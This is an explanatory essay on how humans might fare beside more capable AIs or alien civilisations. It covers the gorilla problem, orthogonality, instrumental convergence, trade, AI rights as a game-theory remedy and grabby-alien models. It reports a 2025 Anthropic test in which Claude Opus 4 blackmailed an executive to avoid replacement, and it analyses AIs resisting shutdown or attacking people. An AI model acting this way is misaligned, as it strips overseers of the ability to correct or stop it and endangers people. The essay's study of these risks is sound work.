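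Grace's point about trust applies to an AI that depends on people. An AI has no legal right to own property or sign contracts, so it would need a person or company to act for it, or a way to pay anonymously. The people it hired could also quit, demand a larger share or go to the police. Cortés's allies could have abandoned him or demanded more too, but he succeeded because they hated the Aztecs more than they feared him.

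## How would humans fare if the outcome turned on a more capable agent's goals?

An agent that needs people's help has a reason to keep them on its side, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans. If it could do everything for itself, people's prospects would depend on whether it wanted them to do well. Bostrom compares this position with that of gorillas. He argues, in a passage on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), that what happens to gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Put together, their reasoning has five steps:

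1. Humans have power over gorillas because humans are more intelligent, although gorillas are stronger.
2. What happens to gorillas therefore depends mainly on what humans want.
3. People will probably build machines much more intelligent than themselves.
4. Those machines would have the same kind of power over people.
5. What happens to people would then depend mainly on what the machines want.

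The first and fourth steps assume that intelligence brings power, which it does only within limits. But even if all five steps are right, they don't establish whether people would fare well or badly. Bostrom writes that humanity's survival would depend on the superintelligence's goals. Predicting disaster therefore requires a further premise about those goals.

### What happened to the gorillas

Mountain gorillas live in two small areas of forest in central Africa. In the late 1960s Rwanda cleared roughly two-fifths of its gorilla park to grow pyrethrum, a daisy used to make insecticide. Poachers' antelope snares also caught gorillas, and some people killed adult gorillas to take their infants as pets. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) reports that the population in the larger area, the Virunga mountains, fell from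 275 in 1971 to 254 in 1981. Hardly anyone involved had anything against gorillas, but they harmed them in pursuit of insecticide, antelope meat or money.

Then human aims changed. Researchers made the gorillas famous, governments and charities paid for patrols, and tourists came to see them. The Virunga population grew to 320 by 1989 and 380 by 2003, even though armed groups and refugees occupied parts of the region. Virunga National Park reports that the latest completed counts found 604 gorillas in the Virunga region and 459 in the other area, a total of 1,063. A Ugandan official said preliminary data from a new census show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

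Robbins and colleagues compared gorilla groups under two levels of protection in the same forest. Rangers patrolled all of it, but the groups that were used to people also had guards throughout the day and vets who treated them for snare wounds and disease. Between 1967 and 2008 these groups grew by 4.1% a year, which doubles a population in 17 years. The other groups shrank by 0.7% a year, which halves a population in about a century. The groups weren't assigned guards at random, but the researchers found that food supply and group size didn't explain the difference. They attribute up to 40% of it to the vets and most of the rest to better protection from poachers. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* reports that almost all the later growth also came from the groups that were used to people.

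People helped the gorillas recover for money as well as out of kindness. In 2008 nearly 20,000 tourists visited the gorillas in Rwanda, and the park service earned about $8 million from their visits. Uganda shares its tourism income with people who live near the forest, partly so that they see the animals as a source of income instead of a threat.

Poaching, habitat loss and war have reduced the number of closely related eastern lowland gorillas by about 60% in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Artenschutz* (2026). They depend on humans as much as mountain gorillas do and are presumably no less intelligent. They have fared much worse because the people around them want different things, or can't get what they want.

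Even the mountain gorillas' success is limited. They have survived, and some get medical care that few wild animals receive, but *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* notes that dense human settlement leaves them almost no room to spread. They have no say in where the park ends. For people too, we should separate three things that could go well or badly:

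- **Survival:** whether humanity continues to exist.
- **Welfare:** how good people's lives are.
- **Control:** whether people can make long-run outcomes follow their considered choices.

A species can survive without being treated well. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any species of wild bird, and people keep breeding more. Most live for only a few weeks, in crowded sheds. An agent that had a use for people could likewise keep them in existence without treating them well.

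### Gorillas did not design humans

The most important difference between the gorillas' case and ours is that people would build their more capable successors on purpose. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, Russell says the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans about ten million years ago. They couldn't choose what humans would care about, but people may be able to choose what machines care about. If people do this well, depending on machines might be comfortable. The Oxford Martin School's page describes this advantage as getting to make the first move.

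Russell doubts that the advantage is worth much under the usual method, in which developers give a machine a fixed objective and it works out how to achieve it. He points out that a very capable machine could cause a disaster simply because people left something important out of its instructions, even if it never became conscious or developed goals of its own. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two, except that a person who gave a powerful enough machine a bad objective might not be able to undo it.

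Humans' position would differ from that of gorillas in other ways, not all of which favour humans. People may be able to negotiate with a machine that learned to think from books they wrote, and gorillas have neither advantage with humans. But gorillas look like us, with faces, hands and infants that cling to their mothers, so they benefit from feelings that evolved to help humans care for one another, which a machine may not have.

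### Whether intelligence improves goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If this is right, people can't count on a superintelligence's intelligence to make its goals good. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, shows why the thesis is plausible. The reward in AIXI's formula is only a number, and the mathematics is the same whether that number rises when someone recovers from malaria or when a factory makes another paperclip.

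The thesis concerns what is possible. It doesn't imply that developers are likely to build Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips.

Some moral realists, who think moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes, are more hopeful. They expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths, as it would mathematical ones, and to act on them. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit supports part of this view. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache next Wednesday. The man makes no mistake about the facts, yet his preference seems irrational. If goals can be irrational, a better reasoner might notice which of its own are and give them up.

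Even if moral truths exist, they would protect humans from a more capable machine only if knowing them changed the machine's goals and if the truths favoured humans. People often do things they believe are wrong, and a machine might likewise know all of ethics without acting on it. If the best possible world is the one with the most happiness, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with minds that are happier and use less energy.

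In 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection, that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that surpasses humans at everything needs general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to question one's goals. But the orthogonality thesis, they argued, is plausible only for the narrower skill of choosing good means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider a goal such as making paperclips.

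A more capable agent might reconsider its goals, but it would need some standard to judge them by. When people reconsider an ambition, they usually compare it with other things they care about, such as their family or their health. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have nothing to compare them with. Skill at achieving goals is enough to win a contest with humans, so the danger doesn't depend on whether "intelligence" also includes the ability to judge goals.

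Human history gives little support to the idea that more capable agents treat weaker ones better. Over the past fifty years, people in rich countries have become kinder to gorillas but have also greatly expanded factory farming.

Heylighen thinks the thesis may hold in the abstract but doesn't apply to language models, because they learn human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. He argues that a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will suggest using wire and machinery, but never people as raw material, even if the technology would allow it, because nothing it has learned makes that a sensible next step. This is a good reason to think that the goals of real machines won't be a random draw from all possible goals. But human writing also contains plenty of greed, deceit and revenge, and a model could understand people's values without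 sharing them.

### Different goals, similar means

An agent doesn't need to dislike people to harm them, as the antelope snares show. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same things along the way. Transpolitica compares these things to money, which helps people whether they want better health care, travel or an education. Similarly, an AI could pursue almost any goal more effectively if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off or change its goal. People control most of the world's resources and might want to switch the AI off, so it could come into conflict with them whatever its final goal was.

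Suppose we choose an agent's desires at random and offer it two doors. The first leads to one fixed outcome, and the second to a room where it can choose among three others. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the second door 75% of the time. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. Being switched off resembles the first door, because the agent can make no more choices afterwards.

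The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory to work out how a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to behave. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He found no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources and improving itself. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

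The size of the tendency matters too. If the first door leads to 1,000 possible outcomes and the second to 1,100, the agent prefers the second only 52% of the time:

1,100 ÷ (1,000 + 1,100) = 52%

An AI can keep many options open either by cooperating with people or by defeating them. Fighting leaves it with more options than cooperating only if it is likely to win, so instrumental convergence is most dangerous when the AI is already far stronger than people.

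Developers don't choose an AI's desires at random, which limits what we can learn from Gallow's calculations. But the situation still isn't safe, because customers will pay for AIs that pursue large, open-ended goals, such as making a company as profitable as possible, and extra resources are most useful for those goals.

One of Heylighen's two other reasons for rejecting instrumental convergence is that real problems are too complex to calculate in full. He argues that a paperclip maker could never list and remove every obstacle, from hurricanes to nesting birds. But companies and governments have never had such a list either, and they still gather money and power and push aside the rivals they can see.

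His other reason is that language models get their goals from users and have no drive to preserve themselves, unlike living things, which evolved one. Russell's argument doesn't require such a drive, since a user's goal can itself be a reason to avoid being switched off. There is also some experimental evidence. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional workplace. In one version, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, so that figure is of little use for predicting behavior in ordinary use, but the test shows that a model trained on human writing can act to protect itself without anyone asking it to.

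Neither thesis shows that a superintelligence would harm people. But together they mean we can't assume that a very intelligent agent would be good, or that an agent with a harmless-sounding goal would leave people alone. The remaining hopes rest on other reasons an agent might have to let people live well, even if it doesn't care much about them.

### Trade

In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), Katja Grace disputes the argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She points out that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes or carrying tiny objects, for very little pay. People don't hire them because nobody can explain the job to an ant or strike a deal with one. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

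Grace is right that a large gap in ability doesn't prevent trade. The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why both sides can gain even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend an hour either making designs or cleaning rooms:

| | Designs in an hour | Rooms cleaned in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The machine gives up 100 designs for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only one, so the person has what economists call a comparative advantage in cleaning. If the machine trades 50 designs for a clean room, it ends up with 50 more designs than if it had cleaned the room itself, and the person gets 50 designs for an hour's work instead of one.

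The person does well here because the machine's time is scarce. Now suppose that anyone can run another copy of the machine for 10 cents an hour. A machine can clean ten rooms for 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than 1 cent a room. After ten hours of cleaning, the person has earned 10 cents. Making designs would have earned only a tenth of a cent, because a thousand designs now cost 10 cents. The person still gains by specializing in cleaning, which pays a hundred times more than making designs, but can't afford a day's food if it costs a dollar.

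Comparative advantage guarantees that voluntary trade leaves people no worse off than they would be if they relied on what they own and didn't trade. A woman who can feed herself from her own field can refuse a bad offer, but someone who owns nothing except the ability to work may have to accept one.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a model of an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, although some less essential work may be left to people. A person's wage then settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work:

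wage = computing power needed × price of computing power

Suppose a worker's job takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, following Carlsmith's central estimate. In 2025, a chip with roughly that capacity cost about $2 an hour to rent. If software could make the chip do everything the worker does, Restrepo's rule implies that the wage would settle at about $2 an hour. If computing became ten times cheaper, the wage would fall to 20 cents. But the wage could stay high if very valuable uses elsewhere kept computing power expensive.

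In Restrepo's model, long-run output is proportional to total computing power, which includes the equivalent of what human workers provide. Workers' share of total income therefore falls towards zero as machines' computing power grows. If 8 billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second and machines provide a thousand times as much, people earn about 0.1% of total income, and output would fall by only about 0.1% if they all stopped working.

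Wages alone don't tell us whether people could live, because machines would also compete for the land that grows their food. A good field of 1,000 square metres can feed at least one person. If its owner covered it with solar panels instead:

- 1,000 square metres × 200 watts of sunlight × 20% efficiency = 40,000 watts
- 40,000 watts × 10¹³ operations per joule = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 4 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 400 machine workers

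The land that feeds one person could power about 400 machine workers running on 2025 chips. The landowner would also need to buy the chips, but one interested only in output would have little reason to grow wheat.

Working horses lost a competition of this kind to tractors and lorries, which did the same work for less than it cost to keep a horse. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, though horses could still pull ploughs and carts as well as ever. Unlike horses, people own land and shares, vote, and can live on the income from any machines they own. But all of these advantages depend on laws that the machines, or whoever controls them, would have to obey.

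### Sparing the Earth

Even an agent with nothing to gain from people might leave them alone if doing so cost almost nothing. Once it could use all the Sun's energy, letting sunlight reach the Earth would be a tiny sacrifice. The Earth is a disc of radius 6,371 kilometres as seen from the Sun, 150 million kilometres away, and the rest of the sunlight misses it:

π × 6,371² ÷ (4π × 150,000,000²) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

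So the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky answers this argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury goods company LVMH, was then worth about $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is $77. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks for it on those grounds. In the same way, an agent that doesn't care about people at all has no reason to give up even a very small share of its resources for them.

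This is correct, but it covers only the case of complete indifference. Arnault does spend money on things he cares about. He and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, a far larger share of his wealth than $77. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might care about people at least slightly, as humans care about many weaker creatures. If saving humanity would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, even slight concern could be enough.

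How much an agent's slight concern for people would save depends on how slight it is. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts, which is around 20 times as much energy as people use today but only about an eighth of the sunlight that falls on their crops. An agent willing to devote that much energy to people could keep them alive, perhaps in artificial surroundings, without leaving them the Earth.

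An agent that left the Earth to humans would give up rock and metal as well as sunlight. The Earth contains about half the mass of the four inner planets, a much larger share than the few parts in ten billion of the Sun's light that it receives. A machine built on Earth would also start with no other planet to use, so leaving people enough farmland could at first mean giving up a large part of the energy available to it. It could move its industry into space and wait for its growth to catch up. A patient agent would lose little by waiting, since Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe carries only about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. But an agent in a hurry, or one afraid of a rival, might not wait.

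A species can die out even when many people care about it and saving it would cost little. Eastern lowland gorillas are dying out, although if protecting them properly cost $100 million a year, that would be less than a millionth of the world's income. War and weak governments explain part of this, and a superintelligence would have fewer such problems. Still, the people who care most about the gorillas don't control the forests where they live, and the AIs that care most about humans might not control what humans need to survive.

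### Laws that make cooperation pay

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs certain rights for the sake of human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they describe an AI whose goals conflict with people's and who can expect people to switch it off or retrain it. Each side has a reason to strike first. The table gives illustrative values for how well each side does, with the AI's first:

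| | People leave the AI alone | People try to shut it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **AI attacks people** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The AI does better by attacking whatever people do. If they keep the peace, it gets 3 instead of 2, and if they attack, it gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred peace, which gives them 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

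Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI with these rights could sell its work and keep the proceeds, so it would lose future income by going to war. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, each gets 4, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives only 3. Neither side then wants to attack if it expects the other to keep the peace. They argue that a right not to be switched off would do less to prevent conflict, because it would help the AI without creating any gain for people.

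The change makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the AI expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0. Both sides need reasons to trust each other, and AIs that had seen people break contracts with other AIs might not have any.

The gain from trade also has to be large enough. If it is worth only 0.5 to the AI, peace gives 2.5 and a surprise attack gives 3, so the dilemma returns. As machines get cheaper and better, people have less to offer them, and an attack on people becomes more likely to succeed. Legal rights for AIs could therefore do the most good early on, while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. I think that is still a strong reason to take the proposal seriously, because what happens then may decide whether later, more capable AIs have any habit of dealing fairly with people.

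The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2009 that law might protect people for longer. If there were many AIs, they would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Robbing people could weaken the laws that protected the AIs' own property, so they might leave human property alone even after people had become too weak to defend it.

Strong parties can keep the law among themselves while breaking it for outsiders. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors then found gold there, and Congress took the land in 1877, while settlers' own property rights continued to work well. A century later, in 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the seizure, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back. The law had recognized their claim, but a court of the country that took the land decided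 what they would get.

### A kind agent in charge

Trade, law and acts of kindness that use few resources matter most if the more capable agent cares little about people. An agent that cares about them a great deal might cure their diseases, prevent their wars and share out more wealth than anyone could use. Humanity's survival would then be secure, and people would be better off than ever. But the agent would also decide which risks people may take, what they may build and how far they may spread, and its view would prevail if people disagreed with it about the long-run future.

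The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave couldn't stop him. On this view, a more capable agent that let people decide everything for themselves would still dominate them if it could withdraw its permission. It would stop dominating them only if it gave up some of its power or they had their own means of holding it to its promises.

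One could argue that people never had much control over the future to lose. Nobody chose the long-run effects of the Industrial Revolution, and most individuals have had little influence on history. A benevolent superintelligence might even give people more of what they want than they could get by themselves. This argument is reasonable for anyone who values control only as a means to good outcomes, provided that the agent's idea of a good outcome is right.

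Control also gives people a way to correct mistakes. Rwanda could stop clearing its park to grow pyrethrum when its people wanted something else, but the gorillas could not make that happen. If a superintelligence misunderstood what makes a human life good, or if its goals slowly changed, people who had kept some control could change course, while people with none would have to persuade the agent that it was wrong.

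## What changes if the more capable agents are extraterrestrial?

People can at least try to choose the goals of the machines they build. They would have no say in the goals of an extraterrestrial civilisation, so their position would be closer to that of the gorillas. Nobody has found any sign of such a civilisation. But if any exist, they are probably far more capable than we are, and they could limit humanity's future even if they never come near Earth.

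### Why other civilisations would probably be older

The oldest civilisations could be more than seven billion years old, according to the historian of astronomy Steven Dick in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). Sun-like stars with rocky planets existed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes another five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, it could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. In our own galaxy, it could have appeared four to five billion years ago, whereas people have had radio for little more than a century.

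Suppose that civilisations appear at a steady rate and that each lasts L years after inventing radio. At any moment, those with radio have had it for between 0 and L years, spread evenly, so the chance that a randomly chosen one has had it for less than a century is 100 ÷ L. That chance is 1% if L is 10,000 and 0.01% if L is a million.

The argument works even if most civilisations destroy themselves quickly. Imagine that 99% last 200 years and 1% last ten million:

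- Short-lived: 0.99 × 200 = 198
- Long-lived: 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000

Long-lived civilizations would then make up 99.8% of those existing at any time. The argument fails only if almost no civilizations survive for long, and Dick admits that we know almost nothing about L, the lifetime of a technological civilization. Our own civilization shows only that L can be at least 100 years.

Dick also expects most of the older civilisations to be artificial. Culture changes much faster than bodies do, so machines could overtake the species that built them within a few thousand years. The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches the same conclusion in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*, and says the astronomer Martin Rees agrees. Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots* describes her "short window observation" that a society that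 learns to transmit radio is probably not far from outgrowing its biology.

The prediction that intelligent species will build machines more capable than themselves generalizes from one planet, where this hasn't happened yet, and some species might decide against it. Even so, machines survive long journeys better than animals do, so any visitors would probably be machines. Their makers' character would be a poor guide to their behaviour, because the makers might have failed to control them.

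### What contact could bring

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) give the broadest survey of possible outcomes in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* They expect aliens to be much stronger than people, partly because of their age and partly because anyone who can cross interstellar space has already done something people can't. The outcome would therefore depend mostly on what the aliens want. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish aliens, who value only their own civilisation, from universalists, who value the same things wherever they occur.

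| The aliens | How people might gain | How people might lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | Humanity unexpectedly defeats them and studies their technology | They take the Earth's resources, or keep people as workers or entertainment |
| Universalist | They share their science and help end hunger and disease | They replace people with something they value more, or destroy them to protect others |
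| Harmful only by accident | People learn that they are not alone | A disease, an invasive species, or an AI that has escaped its makers |
| Undetected or uninterested | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

The universalists' possible reasons for harming people are the least obvious. If they valued the number of living things, they might conclude that the Earth's resources could support more lives without humans. If they valued civilisations, they might attack a young one that was expanding fast, before it became a danger to the rest. Aliens could also harm people without recognising them as intelligent beings, a case Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) consider in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*.

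Baum and colleagues give no probabilities, and they warn that the large number of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. They offer one reason for hope. If rapid growth leads civilisations to exhaust their resources and collapse, the survivors will mostly be those that learned to live within limits, and they would have less need of other planets. But we are more likely to meet aliens that travel than aliens that stay at home, so the first to arrive here could be an exception even if nearly all civilisations were content with what they had.

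### Whether to send messages

Some astronomers have deliberately sent radio messages to the stars, and others think that nobody should. The geographer Jared Diamond said that astronomers who were preparing to send more were naive, even dangerous. He pointed out that when people discovered unfamiliar humans or apes, they often killed, infected or enslaved them. The radio astronomer Martin Ryle, a Nobel laureate, also opposed sending messages, because he feared an attack.

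One reply to the argument that we should hide from aliens is that it is too late. Broadcasts have been leaking into space for about a century, so aliens within 100 light years may already know about us. Another reply is that aliens may be watching and waiting for a deliberate message before they make friendly contact.

The first reply is weaker than it seems. Only about 15,000 of the galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars lie within 100 light years, so the leakage has reached fewer than one star in ten million. A focused beam can also be detected from much further away than stray television signals.

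Baum and colleagues recommend limiting early messages to simple mathematics, because a hostile listener could use details of human biology to design a weapon. Some past messages have described DNA. They also want a formal analysis of the risks before anyone decides what to send. Waiting for that analysis would matter little, since even a reply from 50 light years away would arrive a century after we sent our message. It is harder to settle who decides, because any group with a powerful transmitter can send a message on everyone's behalf, and no one can recall it.

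### How cheaply a civilisation could spread

Distance protects people from other civilisations less than one might expect. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate that a civilisation using the energy of one star could send probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local material. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, because a one-gram acorn can already build an oak tree.

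The energy would come from a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. Automated machines would build the swarm out of the planet Mercury, using power from the first collectors to mine material for more. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the machines would use up the planet in about 31 years. Fixed launchers would then fire the probes, so each probe would need to carry only enough fuel to slow down on arrival.

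For probes that travel at 80% of the speed of light and brake with fusion rockets, the sums are:

- 762 million galaxies × 2 probes each = 1.52 billion probes
- 1.52 billion × 8.99 × 10²⁰ joules per launch = 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules
- The Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts × 1/3 (collectors) × 1/2 (launchers) = 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts
- 1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ 6.3 × 10²⁵ = about 21,600 seconds, or six hours

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Galaxies within reach | Sunlight needed, 30-gram replicator | Sunlight needed, 500-tonne replicator |
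| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last column shows that the argument holds even if the replicator has to be more than ten million times heavier, since 11,400 years is very short compared with the age of a galaxy. It is less certain that any machine could still work after drifting for a billion years and then build an industry on an unfamiliar asteroid.

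If expansion is this easy, others could have done it already. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 263,000 galaxies if they left a billion years ago, and from 77 million if they left five billion years ago. This makes it harder to resolve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens despite so much time and space for them to appear. Intelligent life may be extremely rare or nearly always destroy itself. It may also choose to stay at home, but according to a comment quoted by SciTechDaily, that preference would have to hold without exception across billions of galaxies.

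### A model of expanding civilisations

Another explanation is that such civilisations exist but haven't reached us yet. The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues propose this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which models "grabby" civilisations. These expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there, and stop only when they meet one another. In a region nobody has reached, the chance that such a civilisation has appeared by time t is proportional to (t ÷ k)ⁿ. The model's three parameters are n, k and the speed of expansion.

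The power n comes from the number of "hard steps" in evolution, such as perhaps the origin of life. A hard step usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, so very few planets complete them all. On those few, the steps come at roughly even intervals on average, however difficult each one is. The Earth will be habitable for complex life for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion, and about 1.1 billion remain. If e is the number of hard steps so far, each of these gaps should average 5.4 ÷ (e + 1):

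- 5.4 ÷ (e + 1) = 1.1 gives e = 3.9
- 5.4 ÷ (e + 1) = 0.4 gives e = 12.5

After allowing for other complications, Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a middle value for n and 3 to 12 as a plausible range. If n is 6, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64.

The constant k determines when civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. Humans haven't become grabby and may never do so, but they argue that our date is informative anyway. Similarly, someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could probably jump, without jumping.

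Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none of them. On average, a third to a half of the universe should already be occupied when a new grabby civilisation begins. If the others expanded slowly, we would probably see their regions as patches larger than the full Moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after they become visible, so most observers they haven't yet reached see nothing.

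On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The model also weakens the age argument. If our date is a random draw from the dates when grabby civilisations start, about half of them start later than we do. By the time of a meeting, our descendants could have had as long to develop as their neighbours, so neither side would necessarily be more capable.

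### Whether our early date is evidence

Hanson and colleagues say their model explains why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long. If a planet's chance of producing a civilisation grows with the sixth power of the time it stays habitable, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the very distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Expanding aliens would explain why we appeared early, because they would soon fill the universe, and any civilisation that arises in empty space would have to arise before then.

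A rival explanation is that planets of small stars may be poor places for life, because they are exposed to violent flares and tend to keep one side permanently facing their star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if small stars are almost entirely ruled out, which assumes that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Life on ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of these problems. Nobody has found life on either kind of planet, so the puzzle may not exist.

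A deeper disagreement is about how to reason from our own existence. Our early date is surprising if we should think of ourselves as a random pick from all the civilisations that will ever exist. But a universe without grabby aliens would contain at least as many civilisations at our date as a universe with them, if civilisations arise at the same rate in both. It would also contain many later ones. So our date is no evidence for grabby aliens if we consider only how many observers would find themselves where we are.

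The inference from the empty sky is also open to doubt. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without producing anything we could easily see, so the lack of a visible frontier is weak evidence that nobody is expanding. On this view, searching for small alien artefacts, for instance in images of the Moon, is more promising than searching for visibly rebuilt galaxies. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expanding civilisations change their regions only subtly, the empty sky can't be used to estimate the speed of expansion, which may be lower. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders around occupied regions.

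The numbers therefore depend on several assumptions, including that all civilisations expand at the same speed and never die out. But if even a few civilisations expand without limit, they will eventually take most of the space, and this conclusion requires far fewer assumptions.

### How much humans could ever steer

If humans solved all their problems on Earth, other civilisations could still limit how much of the universe they influenced. At 80% of the speed of light, probes from Earth could reach a region of about 53 cubic gigaparsecs, where a gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light years. Hanson and colleagues, who count many small galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg leave out, put 70 million galaxies in each cubic gigaparsec. They expect each grabby civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million:

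- 53 × 70 million = 3.7 billion galaxies within reach if nobody else is there
- 100,000 ÷ 3.7 billion = 0.003%
- 30 million ÷ 3.7 billion = 0.8%

On these estimates, humanity could occupy less than 1% of what it could reach in an empty universe, which is still at least 100,000 galaxies. Steering them would be a separate problem, because an order sent to a probe a billion light years away takes at least a billion years to arrive. The probe's makers would have to settle its goals before it left.

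Other civilisations also change what would be lost if humans failed. In an empty universe, distant galaxies would stay unused for ever if humanity died out. In the universe Hanson and colleagues describe, another civilisation would take them, so the loss depends on how well that civilisation would use them compared with humans.

In the model, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. Expecting more quiet neighbours therefore means expecting a smaller chance that a civilisation like ours ever spreads.

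### The cosmic host

The others may also care how humans, or the machines they build, use their share. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever agents have preferences that prevail on the largest scale. He thinks a host probably exists, because several different possibilities would each produce one. The universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations. We may be living in a computer simulation, whose operators would belong to the host. A god, if one exists, would also belong to it. Humans might even create a member by building a superintelligence.

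Bostrom suggests that these agents may share norms, as countries do. Some could agree on rules when they meet. Others might never meet but could predict one another's choices and adjust their own. If such norms exist, people may have a selfish reason to follow them, since the agents could reward or punish people or their descendants.

Humans may also have a moral reason to respect the wishes of more capable extraterrestrials. A traveller sharing a sleeping compartment should respect the others' wish to keep the window open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. And if there are moral truths, far more capable minds are more likely than humans to have found them. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others, doesn't insist on its own way and is content with a limited share of resources.

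The proposal bears on how fast to build AI. Bostrom argues that the host may want us to build a superintelligence, and would then dislike delays that made us much less likely ever to build one. It might accept a shorter pause to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its makers intended. But he also describes a case in which the host consists mainly of misaligned AIs that all ended up with the same goal. Such a host might prefer that we fail at alignment too, and pleasing it could then conflict with protecting people.

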